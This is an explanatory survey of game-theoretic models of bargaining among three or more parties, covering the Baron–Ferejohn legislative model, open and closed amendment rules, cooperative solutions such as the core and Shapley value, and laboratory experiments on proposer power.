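# Multilateral and Legislative Bargaining: Models with Three or More Parties

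## What a model of bargaining among three or more parties specifies

Multilateral bargaining is negotiation among three or more parties over how to divide something or which policy to adopt. Examples include legislators splitting a budget, political parties forming a government, and countries writing a treaty. Game theorists study it with models that specify who may make proposals, how many parties must agree, and what happens after a proposal is rejected. Much of the theory concerns how adding parties affects the share each one gets, which parties are included in the agreement, and how often talks stall or fail.

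Suppose three people, A, B and C, are dividing a dollar by majority vote, so any two of them can decide the division. If someone proposes equal thirds, A and B can do better by taking 50 cents each and giving C nothing. C can then offer A 60 cents and keep 40, which both prefer. B now has nothing and can offer C an even split. This can continue indefinitely, because in any division at least one person gets a positive amount, and the other two can vote to take it and share it.

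The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting on its own. When three people divide a dollar by majority rule, the core is empty. Any two of them can take the whole dollar, so an outcome in the core would have to give every pair at least a dollar between them. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least $3, which counts each person twice, so the three people would need at least $1.50, but they have only $1.

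The same problem can arise with more than three parties and with parties of unequal size. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes a 100-seat parliament in which one party holds 35 seats, five others hold 13 each, and 51 votes win. If the large party takes everything, the five small ones can outvote it and take a fifth each. The large party can then offer two of them a third each and keep a third. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Core*, state more generally that in games where a coalition wins either everything or nothing, the core is empty exactly when there is no veto player, meaning a party whose consent is needed for anything to pass.

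When two people must both agree, neither can secure anything alone, so every division of the dollar is in the core and stability doesn't narrow the answer. With three people under majority rule, any two can make a deal without the third, but the third can bid to get back in, so no division is stable. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, the starting point for most later models of the subject, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) addressed this problem by including the legislature's rules in the model. An equilibrium exists once the rules fix who proposes and how the members vote.

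### The parts of a noncooperative model

A noncooperative model describes bargaining as a game in which each party individually chooses the proposals and votes that serve it best. A modeler must specify six things before solving the game. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) ran a laboratory version of Baron and Ferejohn's model in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, and their choices serve as an example.

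| Part | What it fixes | Choice made by Frechette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | What the parties can divide if they agree | $25 among five people |
| Recognition rule | Who makes the next proposal | A random draw, one chance in five each |
| Amendment rule | Whether others may change a proposal before the vote | No (closed rule) in half the sessions, yes (open rule) in the other half |
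| Quota (q) | How many yes votes a proposal needs, counting the proposer's | Three of five |
| Discount factor (δ) | The fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when agreement comes one round later | 0.8 |
| Outcome after failure | What follows a rejected proposal | Another draw and another proposal, with no money for anyone until one passes |

The discount factor can represent impatience or the risk that talks collapse. Baron and Ferejohn had impatience in mind, since legislators who face re-election want benefits for their districts sooner rather than later. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, discuss the case in which the parties don't mind waiting but every refusal carries some risk of collapse. If collapse leaves everyone with nothing, a 20% risk per refusal has the same effect as δ = 0.8.

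Theorists have since varied almost every line of the table. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining* (Eraslan and Evdokimov, 2019) reviews models in which parties have unequal votes or unequal patience, the surplus changes at random from round to round, or parties compete for the right to propose.

### A two-round example

In one example, A, B and C divide a dollar by majority vote under a closed rule. Each has an equal chance of proposing in each round, and the discount factor is δ = 0.8. If the first two proposals fail, everyone gets nothing.

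The game is easiest to solve from the last round. No round follows round two, so a party gains nothing by voting no and has no reason to refuse even an offer of zero. (The usual conventions are that an indifferent party votes yes, and that each party votes as though its own vote decided the matter.) The proposer therefore keeps the whole dollar. Before the draw, each party has a one-in-three chance of being that proposer, so it expects 1/3. This is its continuation value in round one, what it expects to get if the current proposal fails. A round's delay reduces that value to 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.267, which is the least the party will accept in round one.

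Suppose the draw in round one picks A. A needs one more vote, so A offers, say, B 0.267 and C nothing, and keeps 0.733. B votes yes, C votes no, and the proposal passes. If the quota were three instead of two, A would need both of the other votes. Each would still require an offer of 0.267, so A would keep only 0.467.

These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that no party gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Including those points rules out empty threats. For example, B and C could each threaten to refuse anything under 50 cents. If A believed them, A would do best to offer one of them 50 cents, and no party could then gain by changing plans alone, so this would be a Nash equilibrium. It would not be subgame perfect, because a party offered 40 cents would do better to accept than to refuse and expect 26.7 cents.

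Subgame perfection is often not enough to determine the outcome when there are more rounds. Suppose the example has an extra round at the start, and everyone expects that if a party refuses an offer in that round and another party proposes next, the proposer will choose the refuser as its partner. The proposer loses nothing by doing so, since the two available votes cost the same. The party that refuses then has a one-in-three chance of proposing and keeping 0.733, and a two-in-three chance of receiving 0.267. This raises its continuation value from 0.333 to 0.422, and the price of its vote in the first round from 0.267 to 0.338. Every step is consistent with subgame perfection, and the extra money comes only from a shared expectation about how parties treat past refusals.

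With no last round, there is far more room for such expectations, and many different outcomes can be equilibria. Most of the literature therefore focuses on stationary equilibria, which are subgame perfect equilibria in which strategies do not depend on past offers and votes. Frechette and colleagues note that this restriction yields a unique prediction in Baron and Ferejohn's model, and that Baron and Ferejohn defended it by arguing that history-dependent strategies are too complicated to be plausible.

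Binmore and colleagues, writing about two-party bargaining, object that stationarity restricts beliefs as well as behaviour. Suppose a player offers an even split in equilibrium but has demanded 60:40 every time so far. Stationarity requires the opponent to still expect an even split next time. It seems best to treat stationarity as a guess about how people behave, which experiments can check, rather than as a consequence of rationality.

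In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein 1982), two players take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1, with no limit on the number of rounds. Let x be the share a proposer gets. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth δx, and the proposer must offer exactly that. Hence x = 1 − δx, which gives the proposer 1/(1 + δ) and the responder δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.8 the shares are 0.556 and 0.444, and they approach equality as δ approaches 1. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves that this is the only division possible in a subgame perfect equilibrium, even if strategies aren't assumed to be stationary. The proof doesn't carry over to three parties who must all agree.

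A model with three or more parties must specify who proposes after a refusal, whereas with two players the one who refuses is the obvious next proposer. Ray calculates how this choice affects the shares when everyone must agree and play is stationary. If the first party to refuse proposes next, each responder among n parties gets δ/(1 + (n − 1)δ), which is 0.308 for three parties at δ = 0.8. If the next proposer is instead drawn at random after each refusal, each responder gets δ/n, or 0.267. Responders get more under the first rule because refusing gives them the right to propose.

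### Starting from coalitions instead

Cooperative game theory leaves out the proposals, votes and rounds. It specifies only what each possible coalition S can secure for its members, whatever everyone else does. This is called the characteristic function, v(S). For the three people and their dollar, v(S) is 1 if S has two or three members and 0 if it has one. Serrano describes the approach as taking the coalitions and their possible payoffs as given, then studying what each player will get or ought to get. The core is the leading answer to what players will get, and the Shapley value is the leading answer to what they ought to get.

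The answers can differ widely in a small market with one buyer and two identical sellers. The buyer wants a single unit of a good and values it at 1. Each seller owns one unit and values it at 0. Any coalition that contains the buyer and at least one seller can secure 1, and every other coalition secures 0.

In the core, the buyer and the first seller must get at least 1 between them, or they would trade on their own. Only 1 is available in total, so the second seller gets nothing. By the same argument, the first seller gets nothing either, so the buyer gets 1 and the price is zero. If one seller were asking 20 cents, the other could offer to sell at 10 cents, and both that seller and the buyer would be better off.

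For the Shapley value, imagine that the three arrive in random order and that each collects whatever its arrival adds to the worth of those already present. The first to arrive adds nothing. In four of the six possible orders the buyer comes second or third, finds a seller waiting, and adds 1. In the other two orders the buyer comes first, and the seller who arrives next adds 1. Averaging over the six orders gives the buyer 2/3 and each seller 1/6. In general, with n players, player i gets

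the sum, over all coalitions S that contain i, of [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where |S| is the number of members of S. For a seller, the only coalition that counts is the one with the buyer alone, and its weight is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

Serrano sets out four conditions that support calling this rule fair. The payoffs must use up the whole surplus. Players who contribute the same to every coalition must get the same payoff, and a player who contributes nothing must get nothing. The solution to the sum of two games must be the sum of their solutions. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies all four. The last condition has the least to do with fairness and is mostly there for mathematical convenience, but later work replaced it with a more natural one and arrived at the same rule.

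Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained why sellers competing for one customer might still get something. He considered traders with left and right gloves that are worth money only in pairs. One left glove against two right ones is the same game as the buyer and two sellers, and the value for each owner of a right glove is again 1/6. Shapley acknowledged that competitive prices would leave the crowded side with nothing, but pointed out that its members might collude to keep goods off the market. If one of the two sellers agreed to stay out of the market for a share of the proceeds, the buyer would face a single seller, and the Shapley value would then give each side half. This would raise the sellers' combined share from 1/3 to 1/2. The core does not allow for such a pact, because the buyer can always tempt one seller to break it.

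The Shapley value also exists where the core is empty. When three people divide a dollar by majority rule, it gives each of them 1/3, by symmetry. In the two-round example, each person also expects 1/3 before the first draw if proposers choose their partners at random, but the division they reach is 0.733, 0.267 and 0. A cooperative solution can therefore match average payoffs and still be a poor guide to any particular agreement.

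Cooperative theory and noncooperative models rest on different assumptions about promises. Cooperative theory assumes that any coalition can bind its members to any division of what it can secure, and it doesn't model how they reach agreement. In a noncooperative bargaining model, the rules enforce a proposal that passes, but not a promise about future proposals or votes. Before the first draw in the two-round example, A and B would both like a pact to split the whole amount equally if either is drawn to propose. The pact would raise each one's expected payoff from 0.333 to 0.378, at C's expense. But once A is drawn, A can win B's vote by offering only 0.267 and has no reason to offer more. Cooperative theory would let A and B commit to the pact, but in the noncooperative model they can do so only if the rules include a move for signing it.

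When a model spells out the procedure, its answer can depend heavily on details that an outsider may not know. Binmore and colleagues reverse the market above, so that one seller faces two equal buyers, and compare four ways of trading. The seller's share ranges from about half the surplus to nearly all of it. They call cooperative theory "too general" and noncooperative theory "too special", and see the two as complementary. In 1953 John Nash proposed connecting them by looking for explicit bargaining games whose equilibria reproduce a given cooperative solution. When economists find such a game, they know rules of negotiation under which they can safely use the characteristic function instead of modeling the procedure.

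## Random proposers and majority rule: the Baron–Ferejohn model

The basic version of Baron and Ferejohn's model has a closed rule and no last round. In it, n parties with equal votes and equal patience bargain over a surplus of 1. Each round, one party is chosen at random to make a proposal, with equal chances for all, and bargaining continues until a proposal gets q yes votes.

Without a last round there is nowhere to start working backwards. Stationarity makes up for this because it makes every round look the same. Let v be what a party expects just before a draw. In a stationary equilibrium v is the same in every round, and if the equilibrium treats equal parties equally, v is also the same for all of them. Squintani, in *Models of Elections*, solves the majority-rule case in a few steps, which work for any quota:

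1. A party that helps to defeat a proposal expects v one round later, which is worth δv now. It therefore votes for any offer of at least δv.
2. The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides its own. It picks q − 1 parties at random, offers each of them δv, offers the others nothing, and keeps 1 − (q − 1)δv.
3. If the proposal failed, the proposer would get only δv. The parties can't expect more than the whole surplus between them, so v is at most 1/n, and qδv is less than 1. It follows that 1 − (q − 1)δv is larger than δv. The proposer prefers to buy the votes, and the first proposal passes.
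4. Each party proposes with chance 1/n, and some other proposer buys its vote with chance (q − 1)/n. Hence v = (1/n)[1 − (q − 1)δv] + [(q − 1)/n]δv. The terms in δv cancel, which leaves v = 1/n.

So each vote costs δ/n, and the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

With five parties, majority rule and δ = 0.8, the proposer must offer a party 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16 to win its vote. It needs two votes besides its own, so it keeps 0.68 and the division is 0.68, 0.16, 0.16, 0 and 0. A partner accepts 0.16 because it can expect no more by refusing. In the next round it would have a one-in-five chance of proposing and keeping 0.68, a two-in-five chance of getting 0.16 again, and a two-in-five chance of getting nothing. The average is 0.2, which is worth 0.16 after discounting for the delay.

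### How the shares change with the number of parties

The table gives the shares as δ approaches 1, where delay costs almost nothing.

| Parties (n) | Majority: proposer's share | Majority: each partner's share | Ratio of proposer's share to partner's | Parties that get nothing | Unanimity: everyone's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 3 | 2 | 0.200 |
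| 101 | 0.505 | 0.0099 | 51 | 50 | 0.0099 |

Under majority rule the proposer's share falls from two thirds towards a half, and then it hardly moves. A larger group means more votes to buy, but each one is cheaper, and the total bill stays just under δ/2. Meanwhile a partner's share shrinks towards zero, so the ratio between the two grows without limit. (Squintani writes that the proposer's own payoff rises with n. The formula shows that it falls; what rises is the proposer's advantage over a partner.)

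Under majority rule, when δ is close to 1, the proposer gets about its own expected share of 1/n plus the 1/n that each party outside the coalition expected. With five parties, two are left out, so the proposer gets about 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, so the proposer has no such gain. When δ is lower, the proposer gains even under unanimity, because it keeps what the others would lose by waiting. With δ = 0.8 and n = 101, it keeps 0.208 and gives each of the others 0.0079.

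The slow decline in the first proposer's share under majority rule as n grows depends on letting a failed proposer propose again. In *One Bite at the Apple*, Kim (2017) lets each party propose only once and finds that the first proposer's share no longer depends on n. A party that has already proposed expects nothing from further bargaining, so later proposers can win its vote without offering it anything. If the first proposal fails, the other n − 1 parties therefore expect 1/(n − 1) each. The first proposer offers δ/(n − 1) to each of (n − 1)/2 of them, and so gives up δ/2 in total, whatever the size of the group.

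### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

All of this assumes stationary play. Without that assumption the model says very little about who gets what. Baron and Ferejohn proved that if there are at least five parties and

(n + 2) / (2(n − 1)) < δ < 1,

then every possible division of the surplus is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium. The lower limit on δ is 0.875 for five parties, 0.75 for seven and 0.515 for 101, so larger groups need less patience.

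In the strategies behind this result, the parties punish anyone who departs from the expected division. Suppose there are five parties with δ = 0.9, and everyone expects every proposer to give the whole surplus to E. A is drawn and instead proposes 0.4 for itself and 0.3 each for B and C. In the stationary equilibrium, B and C would accept. Here, everyone expects B, D and E to vote no and the next proposer to offer 0.4 to B and 0.3 each to D and E. B does better to wait, since 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is more than 0.3. D and E each get the equivalent of 0.27 instead of nothing. A gets nothing, so it doesn't gain by departing from the plan. If the next proposer, who could be A again, doesn't carry out the punishment, the others punish that proposer in the same way.

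A could not escape punishment by spreading the money more widely. Even if A offered 0.25 to each of the other four, three of them could wait for a proposal that gave them a third each, worth 0.3 after the delay.

The scope for this is smaller with three parties. A proposal passes with two votes, so if the proposer supports it, both other parties must vote no to defeat it. If the proposer keeps only a very small share, no later division can make both of the others better off. Even so, Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2018), in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining*, show that any division that gives all three parties something is an equilibrium outcome for some discount factor. They also construct equilibria in which agreement is certain to come arbitrarily late.

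Since almost any outcome is possible in equilibrium, a prediction requires some way of choosing among equilibria. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), a set of class notes on Baron and Ferejohn's paper, makes their complaint about complexity more specific. Punishment requires parties to know the whole history of offers, which is odd if δ is the chance of re-election, because newly elected members weren't there for the earlier offers. The punishers may also be indifferent between punishing and not punishing, which weakens the threat.

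Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, give another reason. In any equilibrium, parties must take account of things that affect the rest of the game, such as who may propose next. In a non-stationary equilibrium, they must also coordinate on past offers and votes, which have no such effect. Stationary play already leads to immediate agreement, so this extra coordination can't increase the surplus and is never in the parties' mutual interest.

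That argument seems right once the draw has picked a proposer, because the proposer would lose from any more equal arrangement. It is weaker before the draw, when five risk-averse parties would all prefer a guaranteed fifth to a lottery over shares of 0.68, 0.16 and nothing with the same average. History-dependent play could give them that guarantee if they were patient enough, so the case for stationarity rests mainly on simplicity.

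### Unequal chances and unequal patience

In real legislatures some members are more likely to propose than others, and this advantage can lower their expected payoff. Suppose A has a 34% chance of proposing in each round and B and C have 33% each, with δ = 0.8, majority rule and only two rounds. In round two the proposer takes everything, so the continuation values are 0.34 for A and 0.33 each for B and C. A therefore requires a slightly larger share than B or C to vote for a proposal in round one, so B and C each seek the other's vote instead of A's. A gets something only by proposing, and its expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.375 each for B and C.

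With no last round, such a large penalty can't last. A party that expected only 0.25 would accept a smaller share than the others, so proposers would seek its vote. In the stationary equilibrium, B and C choose A as a partner just rarely enough to offset its extra chance of proposing, and all three parties expect a third.

A bigger advantage in proposing does help, though less than one might think. Suppose the chances of proposing are 50%, 30% and 20%, again with δ = 0.8. A then expects only 0.375 of the surplus, and B and C expect 0.3125 each. A needs 0.30 to vote yes, while B and C need only 0.25 each, so B and C always seek each other's vote instead of A's. When A proposes, it chooses B 30% of the time and C 70% of the time, which makes up for C's smaller chance of proposing.

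Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved that whenever agreement takes less than unanimity, each party's expected payoff is the same in every stationary equilibrium, even if the parties differ in patience and in their chances of proposing. *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining* (2010) extends the result to any collection of winning coalitions. The equilibrium strategies may still vary. For instance, five equal parties sitting around a table could each buy the votes of the next two on the left instead of choosing partners at random, and each would still expect a fifth of the total.

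Eraslan also showed that, if all parties are equally patient, a higher chance of proposing never lowers a party's payoff. A parallel result says that, with equal chances of proposing, a party's payoff never falls as its discount factor rises. In this second result, "payoff" can't mean what the party expects before the first proposer is drawn, as a small example shows. Suppose three parties are equally likely to propose, A has a discount factor of 0.9, and B and C have 0.8. In the stationary equilibrium, the smallest share each party will accept is 0.277, compared with 0.267 if all three had a discount factor of 0.8. A's greater patience therefore lets it hold out for slightly more, but it also leads B and C to choose A less often as a partner. Before the draw, A expects only 0.308, while B and C each expect 0.346.

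These examples also expose a weakness in the case for stationary play. Ali and colleagues point out that when parties differ, the equilibrium requires carefully calibrated randomization. A strategy that requires A to choose B exactly 30% of the time is hard to call simple. They also cite Norman's (2002) proof that the equilibrium of a game with a deadline generally does not approach the stationary equilibrium as the deadline moves further into the future. A known deadline could therefore change the prediction even if it were far away.

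### What happens when the next proposer is known

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, nobody knows who will propose next until the current proposal has failed. Ali and colleagues keep the random draws but announce each result one round early, as might happen under a legislative calendar. The first proposer then gets the entire surplus.

Suppose A is the proposer in a group of five and needs two votes besides its own, and the calendar lists B as the next proposer. Everyone expects B to keep everything if A's proposal fails. C, D and E therefore expect nothing from a refusal, and A can win any two of their votes without offering them anything. B would be in the same position one round later, because the calendar would by then list the proposer after B. No party gains by departing from this pattern.

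It is also the only stationary equilibrium. Let λ be the smallest share that any proposer keeps. The next proposer will keep at least λ, so the others can expect at most 1 − λ between them. Since their identities are known, the current proposer can find enough partners among them and has to give those partners at most δ(1 − λ) in total, keeping at least 1 − δ(1 − λ). This bound holds for every proposer, so λ must be at least 1 − δ(1 − λ). Since δ is below 1, this requires λ = 1.

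For example, if δ = 0.8 and the next proposer would keep 0.68, the current proposer can keep at least 1 − 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.744. If proposers keep 0.744, the proposer one round earlier can keep at least 0.795. Repeating the calculation raises this minimum toward 1.

The result holds even without a full calendar of proposers, as long as the parties can always rule out at least q of themselves as the next proposer. It doesn't depend on how patient or risk-averse they are, or on how the draw weights them. If they can rule out q parties with high probability but not certainty, the first proposer still gets nearly everything.

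This extreme outcome requires both that the next proposer is known and that the current proposer can leave them out. If proposers rotate in a known order but everyone must agree, the current proposer has to satisfy the next one too, and patient parties divide almost equally. If a majority is enough but the next proposer is unknown, every vote has some value, and the partners together get about half.

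It also matters that the successor, B, cannot make binding promises. If B could commit in advance to an equal division, C, D and E would have a reason to reject A's offer and wait.

Ali and colleagues note that the US House of Representatives publishes calendars and has rules of priority for who may speak, so future proposers there are at least partly predictable. Openness about procedure, usually adopted for fairness, could therefore concentrate power. They don't suggest that proposers in real legislatures take everything, and they expect weaker effects if parties dislike inequality. Parties may also fail to see who is weak. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that proposers in the laboratory moved towards equal splits as the rules made bargaining strength harder to judge.

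### The open rule

Under an open rule, once a proposal is made, one of the other parties is drawn at random. That party can either endorse the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or offer an amendment, which is a complete new division. If there is an amendment, the parties choose between it and the original, the winner is on the floor in the next round, and payoffs lose another fraction of their value. This continues until a party endorses the proposal on the floor and a majority passes it.

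Under the open rule, the party drawn second can amend the proposal and take the proposer's place one round later. To prevent that, the proposer must offer that party δV, where V is the expected payoff of a party whose proposal is on the floor. This is more than it must offer for a vote under the closed rule. If the proposer offers δV to every other party, no one will amend the proposal, but the proposer keeps little for itself. It can keep more by making the offer to only some of them, at the risk that one of the others is drawn and amends the proposal.

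Squintani works out the open rule for three parties. At δ = 0.8, a proposer who satisfies one of the other two keeps 0.677 and gives that party 0.323. Half the time the draw picks the satisfied party and the proposal passes. Otherwise the excluded party offers an amendment that keeps 0.677 for itself and leaves out the original proposer. The proposer's expected payoff is 0.403. Satisfying both parties would mean giving up 0.645 and keeping a certain 0.355, so the proposer does better by satisfying only one. Under the closed rule the same proposer would keep 0.733. When δ is below about 0.732, delay lowers the expected payoff enough that the proposer satisfies both.

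For five parties and δ = 0.8, Frechette and colleagues report the shares in Baron and Ferejohn's original equilibrium as 0.52 for the proposer, 0.24 each for two partners, and nothing for the other two. Under the closed rule the shares were 0.68 and 0.16. Two of the four parties that might be picked would endorse the proposal, so it passes in the first round with probability one half. On average agreement comes one round late, and the expected value of the surplus falls from 1 to 0.833. The open rule therefore narrows the gap between proposer and partners but wastes a sixth of the surplus. (In the laboratory, delays were less common than this.)

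All of this depends on uncertainty about the second draw. Ali and colleagues find that if proposers and amenders are predictable, the proposer has to share only with the first party that could amend. Many legislatures also require amendments to stay close to the subject of the original proposal, which limits what an amender can take and so can shrink even that party's share.

#### Whom does an amender buy?

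In the original equilibrium, an amender first makes offers to the parties that the standing proposal leaves out, which have the most to gain from replacing it. Primo (2007), in *A comment on Baron and Ferejohn (1989)*, showed that amenders can instead choose partners at random in several different ways, each of which supports its own equilibrium with slightly different payoffs. The share a party requires to endorse a new proposal depends on what it could get by amending that proposal itself, which is the same whether the standing proposal gives it 0.24 or nothing.

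The effect is small in a group of five. If an amender ignores the standing offers and draws its partners at random, the shares at δ = 0.8 become 0.509 and 0.246 instead of 0.52 and 0.24.

#### Voting for a proposal without endorsing it

Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found a larger problem. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a party willing to vote for a proposal would also endorse it. But a party that endorses gives up the chance to amend and become the proposer, which is worth δV. By the time the parties vote on an endorsed proposal, that chance is already gone. If the proposal fails, bargaining starts again with a new draw, so to vote yes a party needs only its discounted share of what everyone expects from a fresh start.

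A proposer can save money by paying the high price to only a few parties and the low price to just enough others to make a majority. Parties paid the low price would amend the proposal if they could, but they will vote for it if another party endorses it. Amendments become more frequent because fewer parties would endorse the proposal.

With 51 parties and δ close to 1, a party needs 0.054 to endorse a proposal and 0.0196 to only vote for it. In Britz and Gersbach's equilibrium, only seven parties get the higher amount, 18 get the lower one, 25 get nothing, and the proposer keeps 0.269. An eighth endorser would raise the chance of passing by 1/50. The proposer gains about 0.250 when a proposal passes instead of going to an amendment, so the extra chance is worth 0.250/50. But the proposer would have to give up an extra 0.034 whenever the proposal passed, which would now happen 8 times in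 50. The expected loss is 0.275/50, which is more than the gain, so the proposer is better off without the eighth endorsement.

In the original analysis, 25 parties would endorse a proposal, which would have a one-half chance of passing in each round, and agreement would come one round late on average. With seven endorsers, the chance is 0.14 and the average delay is 6.14 rounds. The division is also less equal with seven endorsers. Britz and Gersbach's equations imply that a proposer who gave 25 parties enough to endorse would keep a share of about 0.056, roughly a fifth of what it keeps with seven.

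For patient parties and n of at least 9, the number of endorsers k is the whole number that satisfies k² − k ≤ n ≤ k² + k, which is close to the square root of n. The expected delay is (n − 1 − k)/k rounds, which grows without limit as the group grows. With 101 parties there are 10 endorsers and an expected delay of 9 rounds, and with 401 parties there are 20 endorsers and an expected delay of 19 rounds. Under the closed rule, the first proposal passes in a group of any size. For three, five or seven patient parties, half of the others endorse, just as Baron and Ferejohn thought, so experiments with groups of five wouldn't have revealed the problem.

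Britz and Gersbach also compare the two rules for 51 parties at several levels of patience:

| δ | Rule | Parties willing to endorse | Proposer's share | Endorser's share | Share of a party that only votes yes | Expected delay (rounds) | Expected value of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Closed | – | 0.990 | – | 0.0004 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | Open | 50 | 0.500 | 0.010 | – | 0 | 1 |
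| 0.5 | Closed | – | 0.755 | – | 0.0098 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Open | 10 | 0.471 | 0.048 | 0.003 | 4 | 0.333 |
| Near 1 | Closed | – | 0.510 | – | 0.0196 | 0 | 1 |
| Near 1 | Open | 7 | 0.269 | 0.054 | 0.0196 | 6.14 | 1 |

When parties are very impatient, delay would lose them so much that the proposer offers everyone enough to accept immediately. The shares are then those Ray derived for unanimous agreement when the first party to refuse proposes next, because here too a dissatisfied party can take over as proposer. Very patient parties wait a long time but lose almost nothing by it. In both cases the open rule gives a more equal division with little or no loss from delay.

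At δ = 0.5, all 51 parties do worse under the open rule than under the closed rule, because delay destroys two thirds of the expected surplus. Once the first proposer has been drawn, that party expects 0.096 under the open rule and 0.755 under the closed rule. The other 50, before they know who will get an offer, expect 0.0047 each under the open rule and 0.0049 under the closed rule, so the open rule's more equal division doesn't make up for what they lose from delay.

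Britz and Gersbach consider only strategies in which proposers and amenders treat the other parties alike, and they don't rule out other stationary equilibria. They start from a simplified game in which an amendment replaces the proposal without a vote, then show that each equilibrium they find carries over to Baron and Ferejohn's full procedure. They also show that with 15 or more patient parties, any equilibrium of the same type in the full procedure has close to √n endorsers. An earlier paper, *Legislative Process with Open Rules*, had already found that the original equilibrium sometimes fails and that the equilibria typical of larger legislatures involve costly delay.

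Britz and Gersbach suggest that a large legislature could avoid most of the delay by first having a small, representative committee bargain under an open rule. The full legislature would then vote on the committee's division under a closed rule.

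## Laboratory tests of proposer power

In the Baron–Ferejohn model with five equal parties, majority rule and δ = 0.8, the proposer gets 68% of the surplus. In laboratory experiments, proposers in the same position usually keep around 40% if the group can't talk beforehand. They still get more than their coalition partners, and with practice most of them leave two members with nothing.

### A standard session

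Frechette and colleagues ran eight sessions of five students each, four under the closed rule and four under the open rule. In most sessions the students played the game 15 times. At the start of each game, each student wrote down a proposed division of $25. A die roll selected one of these proposals, and the experimenters posted it on a blackboard before the vote.

The students got new secret numbers before every game and kept them until it ended, so they couldn't reward or punish anyone for what happened in an earlier game. They took home $5 plus their earnings from four games, which were drawn at random at the end. Later experiments often use larger sessions and shuffle students into new groups before each game.

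| | Closed rule: predicted | Closed rule: observed | Open rule: predicted | Open rule: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average amount, accepted proposals | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-highest average amount, accepted proposals | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| First proposals that passed | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |
| Proposals giving two members $2 or less in total, last five games | 100% | 65% | 100% | 4% |

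As Baron and Ferejohn predicted, the closed rule produced larger shares for proposers, smaller coalitions and less delay than the open rule. The amounts were far from the predictions, though, and coalitions under the open rule were larger than predicted. In the last five games, 44% of open-rule proposals left out one member and 40% gave everyone at least $4.

Those larger coalitions made sense because the proposers asked for so little. Under the open rule, a proposer who leaves out two members has a 50% chance of facing an amendment, a risk worth taking only for a large share. Frechette and colleagues estimate that open-rule proposers earned $5.03 on average when they left out two members and about $6.13 when they left out one or none.

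The votes help explain the closed-rule results. Students refused every offer below $4, accepted 69% of offers from $4 to $4.99, and accepted 96% of offers of $5 or more. They seem to have judged offers against $5, an equal share of the $25, instead of working out what a refusal was worth. Under the open rule they accepted every offer of $5 or more, even though the equilibrium price of a partner's support there is $6.

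Given these votes, the equilibrium proposal of $17, $4 and $4 would have earned a closed-rule proposer only $7.76 on average, because partners often refused $4. A proposal of $15, $5 and $5 had an 87% chance of passing and would have earned $13.38, but almost nobody tried it. In the last five games, proposers who left out two members asked for $10.37 on average.

In a second closed-rule experiment, Frechette and colleagues extended the session to 25 games and added a sixth participant, who followed a computer program that made increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three games, proposers were asking for $12.05 on average. The sixth participant proposed a split of $15, $5 and $5 three times, and the proposal passed each time, but the students didn't copy it. In the three games where this participant offered partners only $4 or $4.50, all the partners voted no.

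### The pattern across experiments

In *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) pooled the data from majority-rule, closed-rule experiments on the Baron–Ferejohn model through 2018. Their sample covers ten treatments, with three group sizes and discount factors from 0.5 to 1. The most common coalitions are minimum winning coalitions, which have just enough votes to pass a proposal. Proposers ask for more than they offer others, and most groups agree without delay. Play moves closer to the equilibrium as subjects gain experience.

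The theory predicts the size of the proposer's share poorly. Agranov's survey, *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), describes shares below the prediction in one experiment after another. In a working version of their paper, Baranski and Morton (2020) estimated the equilibrium formula for the share directly and found "little support for the theory." When players are more patient (a higher δ), the proposer should have to offer more for each vote and so keep less, but in the pooled data this effect appears only after 11 to 13 games, and the statistical evidence for it is modest.

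Baranski and Morton also find that play after a rejection isn't stationary. The next proposer tends to retaliate against the previous proposer and those who supported the failed proposal. This is a mild version of the punishments that can make almost any division an equilibrium. The stationary equilibrium still predicts several of the broad patterns correctly.

### What happens when the parties can talk

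Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, let the members of a five-person group send messages to one, several or all of the others after the draw but before the proposal. In theory, these messages don't change the stationary equilibrium, because a promise to accept less than the continuation value isn't binding. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, repeated the experiment with a quota of five. Both experiments used δ = 0.8 and a surplus of 250 tokens. The table covers the last five of 15 games, and the observed shares come from first proposals that passed.

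| | Majority, no chat | Majority, chat | Unanimity, no chat | Unanimity, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's predicted share | 68% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Proposer's observed share | 44% | 58% | 26% | 20% |
| First proposals that failed | 13% | 15% | 44% | 7% |

Under majority rule, members used chat to bid for places in the coalition. In 93% of the late conversations, at least one member told the proposer how much they wanted for their vote, usually in private. In one exchange, a member asked for 50 tokens, the proposer suggested 40, and the member agreed. Fewer than 5% of members appealed to fairness in the late games.

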